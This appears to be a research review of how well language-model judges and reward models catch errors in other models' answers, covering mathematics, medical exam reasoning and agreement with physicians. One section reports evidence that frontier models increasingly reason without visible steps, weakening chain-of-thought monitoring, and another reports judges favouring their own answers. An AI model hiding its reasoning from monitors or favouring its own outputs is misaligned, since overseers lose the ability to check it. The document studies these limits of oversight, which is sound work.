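In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent. In the earlier example of a solver with 60 percent accuracy, these two rates gave gains of about 21 points and 2 points. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. They accepted most correct solutions from every solver, and a slightly larger share from strong solvers.

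This result is hard to explain if judges only compare answers. Qwen2.5-72B would then have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on 83 percent of these problems, even though open-ended mathematics problems can have many different wrong answers.

Two other factors could explain part of the fall. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so they may share more mistakes than Qwen2.5-72B and Llama do. But GPT-4o, which is unrelated to the other solvers, also caught far fewer errors as the solvers improved. Faulty answer keys could contribute too, because a strong solver is more likely to give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But for this to explain the whole fall from 68 to 17 percent, about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers.

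The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Judges accepted more of the right solutions on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected didn't consistently rise or fall with difficulty. Strong solvers tend to make their errors on hard problems, and this finding suggests that the problems' difficulty isn't the main reason judges miss those errors.

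The results differed for two Qwen3 judges that reasoned at length. They caught more errors on easier problems, but still caught fewer errors by stronger solvers. The same decline appeared with a 235-billion-parameter judge, and when the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before grading it.

### Why wrong solutions pass

In one of the study's examples, two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the task is to find the chance that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (a chance of 1/36) or both pick odd primes (25/36), so the answer is 26/36.

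Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly but included the odd sums in its total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, and the rest of its solution followed consistently from that mistake to an answer of 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false premise in its own explanation and accepted the solution.

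The judge had the knowledge it needed to reject GPT-4o's solution, since adding 2 and 2 disproves the premise. It had also reached the right answer when grading Llama's solution, though Llama's list of cases may have helped. The radial path in the anatomy example has the same structure, but there the judge also needs knowledge of anatomy.

To see whether this was common, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These became rarer as the solvers got stronger. But GPT-4.1-mini may have missed more errors in stronger solvers' work, even though it was told that every solution was wrong. A more direct test would take one solver's wrong solutions and compare how often judges reject those with surface errors and those without.

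Judges can also err by rejecting correct solutions. In another example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, which then holds six balls, two of them the same color. Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if he picks either of the two matching balls, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small solver got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

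The judge's own solution contained such mistakes in 39.1 percent of wrongful rejections on hard problems. The other 61 percent need another explanation, unless GPT-4.1-mini, which checked for these mistakes, missed some of them.

On some hard logic questions, judges did worse than guessing. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers think this happened because judges compared the solver's answers with their own. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match it. It rejects every right answer and about half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 25 percent.

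The judge's weakness and the solver's strength therefore have largely separate effects. When the judge fails to solve a hard problem, it becomes more likely to reject right answers to it. As the solver gets stronger, the judge accepts more wrong answers, even on the same problems.

### Where a stronger judge adds little

Across all the problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. In approximate results from mathematics, this relationship was weaker on the hardest and easiest problems.

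| Problems, by how often the 15 models solved them | Judges compared | Accuracy as solvers | Balanced accuracy as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 60% and 40% | Both about 70% |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B and a weaker model | 80% and 50% | 75% and 70% |
| 90–100% | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B | Both nearly 100% | About 10 points apart |

In the last row, both models solved nearly all the easy problems, but one was clearly better at grading them.

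The researchers also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges that filter a solver's answers. GPT-4o's advantage was small on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and whenever the solver was strong. The two judges performed similarly in these cases because neither helped much, so the small gap doesn't show that the cheaper judge is good enough. With strong solvers, neither judge improved accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

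Grading helps less when a strong solver leaves fewer errors to remove, but here GPT-4o also lost much of its advantage in catching errors. On the logic and reading questions, each judge rejected fewer than half of the strongest solver's wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was slightly better overall because it accepted more of the right answers. For a user in this position, the relevant comparison is between using either judge and accepting the solver's answers.

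The same judge can help a weaker solver much more than a stronger one. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma-2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

A judge can also help when it is only slightly stronger than the solver. On the same problems, GPT-4o scored 95.2 percent as a solver and Qwen3-4B scored 93.8 percent, a capability gap of +1.4 points. Filtering Qwen3-4B's answers through GPT-4o raised their accuracy to 95.4 percent, removing about a quarter of the errors. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check an answer, compared with 482 to write one.

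### Small judges and larger solvers

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges improve a solver's final answers. Its benchmark, JETTS, paired ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with eight solvers of 6.7 to 72 billion. In the main task, a judge picked the best of ten answers by the same solver. The solver wrote one answer greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, and the other nine with some randomness.

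Zhou and colleagues scored each judge by the fraction it achieved of the possible improvement over the greedy answer. If greedy answers are 60 percent accurate, perfect choices would be 80 percent accurate, and the judge's choices are 65 percent accurate, the score is 0.25. A negative score means taking the greedy answer would have been better.

In mathematics, the choices of a judge with about a tenth as many parameters as the solver lowered accuracy on average, but judges did better as their size increased relative to the solver's. In instruction following, judges helped on average even when much smaller than the solver. In code, the average score was negative at every size ratio, so the size gap alone can't explain judges' difficulty there.

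On instruction-following tasks, judges helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer follows instructions. The small judges may therefore have been good at choosing answers that another model would pick, without being good at detecting a stronger solver's mistakes.

Size is also an imperfect measure of ability. Some of the 7-billion-parameter solvers specialized in mathematics or code, so a larger judge wasn't always the better solver. The judges' training emphasized instruction following, and some small judges did worse on code than an ordinary Llama model of similar size. These results are therefore weaker evidence about the capability gap than the comparisons in *Variation in Verification*.

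No judge reliably outperformed self-consistency, a simple alternative, on two mathematics sets. A few judges with 70 billion parameters sometimes did, mainly when the solver was weak or of medium strength.

The judges may have relied partly on style. On RewardBench, where the two answers in a pair come from different models, one 8-billion-parameter judge was only 4 points less accurate than its 70-billion-parameter version. When all the answers came from one solver, the larger version was far more useful, scoring 0.177 compared with the smaller version's 0.039. Answers by one solver differ less in style, so a judge has to rely more on their content. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 attempts to revise answers using judges' feedback and found judges praising flawed solutions for being easy to follow.

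A small model with suitable training can still check a larger one's work well. In a second task, judges chose among partial solutions as the solver wrote them. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on mathematics scored 0.195 across mathematics and code, while the best 70-billion-parameter judge scored 0.138.

### Judges trained on older answers

As described earlier, Singh and colleagues found that training a weak judge on a stronger solver's mistakes helps, so those mistakes must leave some signs that the judge can recognize. Their full results show how much the judge's error detection depends on this training.

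In the test, each pair contained a right and a wrong answer by the same solver, and the older and newer solvers answered the same questions. A judge had to choose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so independent guesses would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics problems that weren't in the training data. The judges learned to imitate GPT-4o's correct verdicts and to prefer them to incorrect ones.

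| Judge | Untrained: older answers | Untrained: newer answers | Trained on older: older answers | Trained on older: newer answers | Trained on newer: older answers | Trained on newer: newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

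The untrained judges also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Training on older answers can't have caused that loss, so it fits the idea that stronger solvers' mistakes are harder to detect. But in eight of the nine combinations of judge and training method tested, judges trained on the newer answers did better on them than on the older ones. How hard a mistake is to detect therefore depends partly on whether the judge was trained on similar ones.

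Training on newer solvers' answers helped even judges that were weaker than those solvers. Singh and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B solved 23 and 26 percent of the problems before this training, roughly 16 to 26 points below the newer solvers they graded. Training on the newer answers made the two judges 4.0 and 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than training on the older ones did.

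Mistral-24B was 81.3 percent accurate when grading new answers to questions it had seen in training, compared with 71.1 percent for unseen questions. It may have learned the correct answers to the training questions, which would support the view that having the answer makes grading easier.

On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the trained judges lost at most 1.8 points when judging newer answers instead of older ones, and training on newer answers improved their accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points. But they were less accurate overall than on mathematics, so the smaller loss doesn't mean they judged these answers well.

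Keeping a judge up to date takes more than a short round of extra training. In one comparison, briefly training older judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 points for Mistral-24B, with no change for Ministral-8B. Training judges on newer answers from the start raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points. Both methods need pairs of known right and wrong answers, which are hard to get for questions that only the strongest solvers can answer.

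### Reasoning that isn't written down

A judge that checks a model's written reasoning can find a mistake only if the mistake appears there. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one model review another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests suggest that the written reasoning may show less of the work in future, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible steps.

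*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

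These tests measure what models can do without writing, not how often they leave out steps when a user asks for an explanation. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing. The researchers expect written reasoning to become a less reliable way to monitor models as they become more capable.

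When a solution leaves out steps, checking it loses much of its advantage over solving the problem. In the prime-number problem, GPT-4o wrote down the false claim that both numbers must be odd, so a careful judge could have tested it. If a solver wrote only "25/36", the judge would have to solve the problem itself.

A solver might also reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, then produce an explanation that omits the step where it went wrong. In the anatomy example, it might choose the radial nerve based on the false premise that this nerve touches the bone at the surgical neck, but write only that the radial nerve runs along the humerus and that fractures can injure it. Both statements are true, so a judge that checked each sentence would find no error. To reject the answer, the judge would need the fact that the axillary nerve is at greater risk at the surgical neck.

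## Choosing among reasoning paths in medical exam questions

A judge that lacks a medical fact can't recover it by rereading the argument, and missing facts cause many of the errors on medical questions. The error analysis in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) found that limited medical knowledge held the models back more than faulty logic did. In *MedCoast* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues inspected 50 answers by hand. Of the 30 wrong answers, 19 showed a gap in medical knowledge, and only 2 had reasoning that contained the evidence for the right answer even though the model chose another. A trained judge had already steered the solver away from paths it scored badly, so mistakes that a judge can spot may be rarer in this sample than in ordinary answers.

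In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured which medical errors a judge catches. They inserted 14 types of error into sound reasoning, had physicians review the results, and trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model on 6,870 questions. On 6,500 other questions, this judge caught 97.5 percent of the steps with an altered number, 67.2 percent of those with a false medical fact, and 53.4 percent of those affected by a missing earlier step. Missing steps may be harder to catch because they leave no sentence to mark as wrong, whereas an altered number often contradicts other text.

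Training can narrow these differences. Including examples with missing safety checks raised the judge's detection of that error by 20 points. But the training has to be medical. The best process reward model trained on mathematics caught 31.7 percent of all wrong steps, while the medical one caught 75.7 percent.

### Five models that rate one another

Zhan and colleagues tested whether models can pick out good medical reasoning by rating one another's reasoning paths. Each of five models wrote one path for each of 244 questions from HeadQA, 1,273 from MedQA and 500 from PubMedQA. The researchers tried all 26 pools of two to five models. Each model in a pool rated every path, including its own, on the 0-to-5 scale described earlier, and the prompt didn't reveal which model wrote which path. The system returned the answer from the path with the highest combined rating, and the researchers compared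 the results with a majority vote over the same answers.

| Method | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B alone | 43.0% | 31.0% | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 70.9% | 57.0% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 72.1% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 alone | 82.0% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B alone | 83.6% | 79.0% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Best vote (Llama, Phi-4, GPT-oss) | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
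| Best ratings (DeepSeek, Llama, Phi-4, GPT-oss) | 85.7% | 82.7% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

The best pool averaged 82.0 percent, 4.3 points above the best single model. Every pool that included GPT-oss-20B had a higher average than GPT-oss-20B alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular combination. But part of the gain comes from comparing the pool with a single model across all three sets. GPT-oss-20B is the best solver on the two exams but only the third best on PubMedQA. Using GPT-oss-20B for the exams and Llama for PubMedQA would average 79.3 percent without a judge, and the best pool beats that by only 2.7 points.

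Zhan and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek helps as a judge despite being a weak solver, because it penalises flaws that the stronger models overlook. The evidence for this is very weak. Adding DeepSeek to Llama, Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B raised the average from 81.6 to 82.0 percent, or four more right answers out of 2,017. Adding it slightly lowered accuracy on MedQA with two other versions of the judging prompt.

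The method also requires many model calls. Five models need 5 calls to write their paths and 25 more to rate them. The study does not compare this with using the same 30 calls to get more answers from GPT-oss-20B and taking the most common one.

All five models are small by current standards. *From Small to Large* reports that the strongest models now exceed the human-expert baseline on MedQA and PubMedQA, while most of the smaller models in that study trail expert level by 8 to 21 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how small models grade each other than about grading that involves frontier models.

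### Without the solver's own rating

A model may favour its own reasoning path, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the test without self-ratings. Pools that included GPT-oss-20B changed little, averaging 79.0 to 82.1 percent. The four pools of three or more models in which Phi-4 was the strongest solver did much worse.

| Pool, without self-ratings | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
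| Phi-4 alone, for comparison | 82.0% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Phi-4 | 75.8% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen, Llama, Phi-4 | 74.2% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Phi-4 | 74.2% | 62.8% | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek, Llama, Phi-4 | 75.8% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 75.2% |

All four averages are below Phi-4's own. On MedQA, the worst pool scored 12 points lower than Phi-4 alone, a difference of about 150 questions. Including self-ratings had hidden some of this loss, but even then the same pools averaged only 72.8 to 76.1 percent. The paper's statement that peer review consistently beat individual models therefore doesn't hold for these pools, with or without self-ratings.

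Phi-4 is the strongest model in these pools on MedQA. Without self-ratings, only weaker models judge its reasoning path, and they override the best solver whenever they prefer another path. The losses are consistent with the view that overriding doesn't help when the judges are weaker than the solver.

However, a negative capability gap can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek and Qwen also appear in a pool with GPT-oss-20B, which is further ahead of them than Phi-4 is. On MedQA, that pool scored 79.9 percent without self-ratings, slightly above GPT-oss-20B's own 79.0, whereas the same two weak judges lowered Phi-4's score by more than 11 points.

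The difference may lie in how the strongest model rates the others' paths. Suppose its own path is right and gets a 4 from both weaker judges, while a weaker solver's wrong path gets a 5 from the other weak judge. If the strongest model gives that wrong path a 4, the wrong path wins with a mean of 4.5. If it gives the wrong path a 1, the mean is 3 and the right path wins. A strict judge's low ratings of the alternatives can therefore help its own path win, even though it never rates itself. It is only a guess that GPT-oss-20B was stricter than Phi-4, but the example shows a weakness in the design. Each path has a different set of raters, so a high score can reflect either good reasoning or lenient judges.

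On PubMedQA, by contrast, three of the four pools beat Phi-4, and DeepSeek, Llama and Phi-4 together reached 80.2 percent, 4.8 points above the best of the three alone. PubMedQA supplies the research abstract, so the judge can check each claim against it. The gain fits the idea that checking is easier than solving only when the judge has the evidence. But Llama is also slightly more accurate than Phi-4 on PubMedQA, so replacing Phi-4's answer does less harm there, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

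### Rating models and rating paths

The judges rated Phi-4's paths 4.4 on average and GPT-oss-20B's 4.1, although GPT-oss-20B was right more often overall. Phi-4 was better on PubMedQA by 3.0 points, but GPT-oss-20B led by 5.9 points on MedQA. On HeadQA the two were only four questions apart.

PubMedQA alone probably does not explain Phi-4's higher rating. It contributed about a quarter of the questions. If the judges had rated the two models equally on the rest, they would have had to rate Phi-4 about 1.2 points higher on PubMedQA to produce the overall difference, which is a lot for a 3-point lead in accuracy. They probably also preferred Phi-4's paths on questions where GPT-oss-20B was the better solver.

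A less interesting possible explanation is that some paths were cut off before they were finished. The researchers limited each path to 1,024 tokens, and GPT-oss-20B took about 21 seconds per MedQA question, at least twice as long as any other model, so it may have written more. If the limit cut off some of its paths, judges would have been right to mark those down. Part of the gain from peer review would then come from replacing unfinished answers, which are much easier to spot than false premises.

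Zhan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between a model's mean rating and its accuracy, but this is based on five models, one of which, DeepSeek, is far behind the rest. With so few points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.99. More importantly, the correlation is little evidence that the ratings help choose the right path. A judge that recognised each model's style and always gave DeepSeek a 3 and Phi-4 a 4 could produce a high correlation without distinguishing right from wrong on any question. The relevant measure is how often the right path gets a higher rating than a wrong path for the same question, as in Landesberg's comparison within prompts.

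Ties are another problem. About 15 percent of the choices ended in a tie, and the system then took the path generated first. If the weaker models' paths came first, they would have won ties against better paths. Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonMed*, had the same problem when they selected the best two of up to nine medical paths per question. They dropped numerical scores because several paths could get the same score, and had the judge pick the best two directly.

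The majority-vote baseline is also odd. When two models disagree, their vote is a tie. If ties always go to the same model, the vote is exactly as accurate as that model, because its answer is always chosen. Yet on PubMedQA, the three two-model votes that Zhan and colleagues list were less accurate than either of their members. For example, Llama and Phi-4 scored 75.4 and 73.6 percent alone but 70.2 percent as a pair. The tie-breaking order must have varied between questions, or something else lowered the votes' accuracy. Either way, the advantage of ratings over voting may be smaller than reported.

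### Trained judges against the most common answer

*MedPRMBench* includes a more careful comparison, in which the same judge scores many paths from one solver. Three 8-billion-parameter solvers each wrote 64 paths for every question in MedQA and in MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues' process reward model scored each step, and the lowest step score became the path's score.

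The researchers used the scores both to select the highest-scoring path and to run a weighted vote, in which each path adds its score to the total for its answer. If 40 paths choose "radial" with an average score of 0.3 and 24 choose "axillary" with an average of 0.6, the totals are 12 and 14.4, so "axillary" wins. Self-consistency would have chosen "radial" because more paths chose it.

| Solver and questions | Self-consistency | Weighted vote | Highest-scored path |
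|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 75.10% | 76.12% | 73.06% |
| Meerkat-8B, MedQA | 75.81% | 76.04% | 70.07% |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedQA | 78.00% | 79.10% | 78.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 62.59% | 62.85% | 61.22% |
| Meerkat-8B, MedMCQA | 62.71% | 63.23% | 60.46% |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedMCQA | 66.24% | 66.77% | 65.67% |

The weighted vote beat self-consistency in all six comparisons, but by at most 1.10 percentage points. That largest gain, for UltraMedical on MedQA, amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 1,273, and it was the only one that remained statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. Choosing the highest-scored path did worse than self-consistency in five of the six comparisons.

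The judge catches three quarters of the planted errors in its test, but these came from the same process as the errors in its training and may be easier to recognise than the mistakes a solver makes unprompted. This could partly explain why the judge adds so little. The answer counts also hold information that the judge doesn't get from reading one path, since an answer such as "axillary" is more likely to be correct if the solver reaches it by many routes. Choosing the path with the highest score ignores this information and, with 64 paths to choose from, favours any wrong path that the judge overrates.

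*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports similarly small differences. On PubMedQA, taking the highest-scored path was right 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for taking the most common answer. On a second medical set, CECMed, the highest-scored path did worse, with 39.6 percent compared with 41.4 percent.

### Judges that look facts up

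If missing facts are the main difficulty, a judge that can look them up should do better. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge, Med-TIV, from Llama-3.1-8B. Med-TIV reads a reasoning path, writes a search query, reads passages from medical textbooks and research abstracts, and repeats this until it is ready to accept or reject the path. The researchers rewarded it for correct verdicts on whole paths, without using labels for individual steps. Before each round of training, they had the judge grade each example eight times and dropped the examples it always got right or always got wrong, because it would learn nothing from them.

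In the main test, each solver wrote up to 32 paths per question, and the system took the most common answer among the paths that Med-TIV accepted. The table shows the results on MedQA. Llama-3.1-8B itself answered 70.9 percent of these questions correctly before the training, so its accuracy gives a rough capability gap for each solver. (After training, and with a search tool, the judge may well be a better solver than that.)

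| Solver | Approximate capability gap | One answer | Self-consistency | With Med-TIV | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.0 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% | 8.9 points |
| AlphaMed-7B | −0.1 | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −2.3 | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |

The gain over self-consistency nearly disappears as the solver catches up with the judge's base model. Stronger solvers leave fewer errors to remove, but that explains only part of the decline, because Med-TIV also removed a smaller share of the errors that remained after self-consistency: about 26 percent for the weakest solver, 6 percent for AlphaMed and 3 percent for the strongest. No judge could have corrected some of these errors, because the solver never wrote the right answer, and the share of such errors may differ between solvers.

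Two comparisons in the paper give mixed evidence on whether Med-TIV largely decides the answer itself, with the solver only supplying candidates. If it does, final accuracy would depend on what the judge knows or can find, as predicted by the view that a judge can grade only what it could solve. The first comparison fits this reading, since the solvers started 12 points apart and finished within 1 point of each other. In the second, the same two 7-billion-parameter solvers had no common ceiling, with Qwen finishing at 70.5 percent and AlphaMed at 77.1.

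That second comparison also separates the effect of search from that of training. A judge trained without the search tool raised Qwen from 61.0 to 69.6 percent and AlphaMed from 71.0 to 76.1. Adding search raised each score by only about 1 more point, which is surprisingly little if missing facts are the problem. The judge may already recognise many facts that the solver fails to recall, or it may not search for the right fact, such as the course of the radial nerve, when nothing in a path looks wrong.

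On MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions, Med-TIV raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 12.2 to 16.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues note that their library may lack recent findings, information on rare diseases and regional guidelines.

### Changing only the judge

No published study appears to give judges of different measured ability the same medical exam paths and report how their ratings change with the capability gap. Zhan and colleagues change the candidates whenever they change the judges, and the Med-TIV results come from changing the solver. A few other studies keep the paths fixed and swap the judge, but none measures how well each judge answers the same questions.

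Zhong and colleagues ran the closest test. They had five solvers write reasoning paths, then had three models trained as medical judges choose among the same paths. Two of the judges, MedS3 and Med-PRM, have about 8 billion parameters each, while MedCoast's judge has 149 million and can only output a score. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the datasets used in MedCoast's training, with a fixed limit on generated text.

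| Solver | Self-consistency | MedS3 | Med-PRM | MedCoast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 59.8% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 61.1% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.9% | 46.8% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 41.6% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 34.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.4% | 42.5% | 46.8% | 41.7% |

MedS3 was the best of the three judges for four of the solvers, but all three judges made OLMo's results worse. The smallest judge improved on self-consistency for three solvers and sometimes beat a judge more than 50 times its size. This is evidence against the idea that a judge must be able to produce a medical answer to grade it. The ranking of the judges also varies between studies. When Zhang and colleagues used MedS3 and Med-PRM to choose among Qwen2.5-7B's paths on MedQA, Med-PRM came out 5 points ahead and MedS3 did slightly worse than self-consistency.

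*MedPRMBench* compares many more judges on identical reasoning, although the errors in it were planted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best judge without special training, accepted 74 percent of correct steps and 21 percent of wrong ones. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught more of the wrong steps, but only because it rejected nearly everything. It accepted 16 percent of correct steps and 14 percent of wrong ones. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, accepted 96 percent of correct steps and 90 percent of wrong ones. Judges of similar overall quality can therefore err in opposite directions, and model size doesn't predict which way.

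Outside exam questions, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on the same records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Some records contained planted errors, such as a wrong patient or a tenfold dose. Each judge's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of correct records it flagged. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, with Qwen3-32B scoring 0.81 and Qwen3-8B scoring 0.67. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma-27B scored 0.73, while the general model of the same size scored 0.81. MedGemma-27B also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and every other judge caught all nine.

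The information shown to the judges mattered more than the choice of judge. Showing them the patient data that the hospital system had returned, in addition to the agent's actions, raised the average score by 0.39, nearly three times the difference between the two Qwen models. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

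## Grading open medical answers against physicians' judgments

Developers also use judges to measure how good a medical model is, by reporting the share of its answers that the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 answers and wrongly rejects 10 others, the mistakes cancel out and that share is still right. But if the judge makes more mistakes of one kind than the other, the share is wrong, and if the imbalance differs between medical models, their ranking may be wrong too.

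A program can't grade open answers by matching option letters, so researchers check model judges against physicians. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model judges. Where those studies compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

### How closely judges match physicians

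*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine judges with ten physicians. Its dataset, MedQADE, has 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use, each with answers from five models. The physicians marked answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten marked the answers to the same 200 questions. Two marked the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote where those two left an answer unresolved. The judges had the same criteria as the physicians, and both groups saw the flashcard's answer.

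On the 200 shared questions, kappa averaged 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the physicians' majority, and the other eight judges scored 0.327 to 0.616. These figures leave out answers that a rater declined to mark. Physicians declined more often than most judges, especially on hard questions, so the comparison probably slightly favors the physicians.

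Five of the judges had also answered the questions.

| Model | Accuracy as a solver | Agreement with physicians as a judge (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 0.327 |

Models that answered more questions correctly were mostly better judges. GPT-5 Nano may be an exception because it reasoned a little when answering and not at all when judging. Qwen3-4B could answer only a fifth of the questions, but its judgments matched the physicians' majority on 79 percent of the answers. Rejecting every answer would have matched about 60 percent. Qwen3-4B could probably judge answers to questions it couldn't answer itself because it saw the flashcard's answer.

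OpenAI made a similar comparison for HealthBench, where the judge grades against written criteria instead of a single right answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that agreement between physicians and the grader, GPT-4.1, ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did agreement among physicians. The grader's macro F1, which averages its F1 on met and unmet criteria, was 0.71. These figures don't apply to GPT-5.4, which grades HealthBench Professional.

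Matching physicians' agreement with one another is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In 29,511 cases, each marked by two to five physicians, Borgohain and Mariathas found a split in 22.5 percent. But differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their marks, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Disagreement of that kind largely cancels out over thousands of cases, whereas a judge that leans towards accepting does so in all of them. (Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while medical uncertainty that no extra information could resolve had no measurable effect.)

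A high rate of agreement also guarantees little about rankings. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge grades a share r of each model's answers correctly, and nothing else is known about its mistakes, only models whose scores differ by more than 2(1 − r) are certain to be ranked correctly. Gemini 3 Flash matched the physicians on 87.8 percent of answers, so the gap would have to be more than 24 points in the worst case, where all the mistakes raise one model's score and lower the other's.

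### Favoured relatives and missing abstentions

Some of the mistakes in MedQADE may favor a judge's own answers or those of related models. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's marks with the average marks that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. In five of six pairings of models from the same family, the judge also accepted the other model's answers more often, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Biases of this size could erase Gemini 2.5 Flash's 9.4-point lead over GPT-5 Nano.

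However, the comparison doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency. A judge whose acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher than other judges' for every solver would appear to favour itself by 10 points. The comparison also uses other judges as the baseline rather than physicians, so a model can look biased when it correctly accepts its own answer and weaker judges reject it.

The judges rarely abstained. The median physician declined to mark 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51 percent of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with physicians never abstained. A developer who wants to send doubtful grades to a physician therefore can't use the judge's abstentions to find them. The two weakest judges abstained most, on 4.2 and 6.4 percent of answers, but one of them, Qwen3-4B,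 abstained slightly less often on hard questions than on easy ones.

### One judge, five solvers

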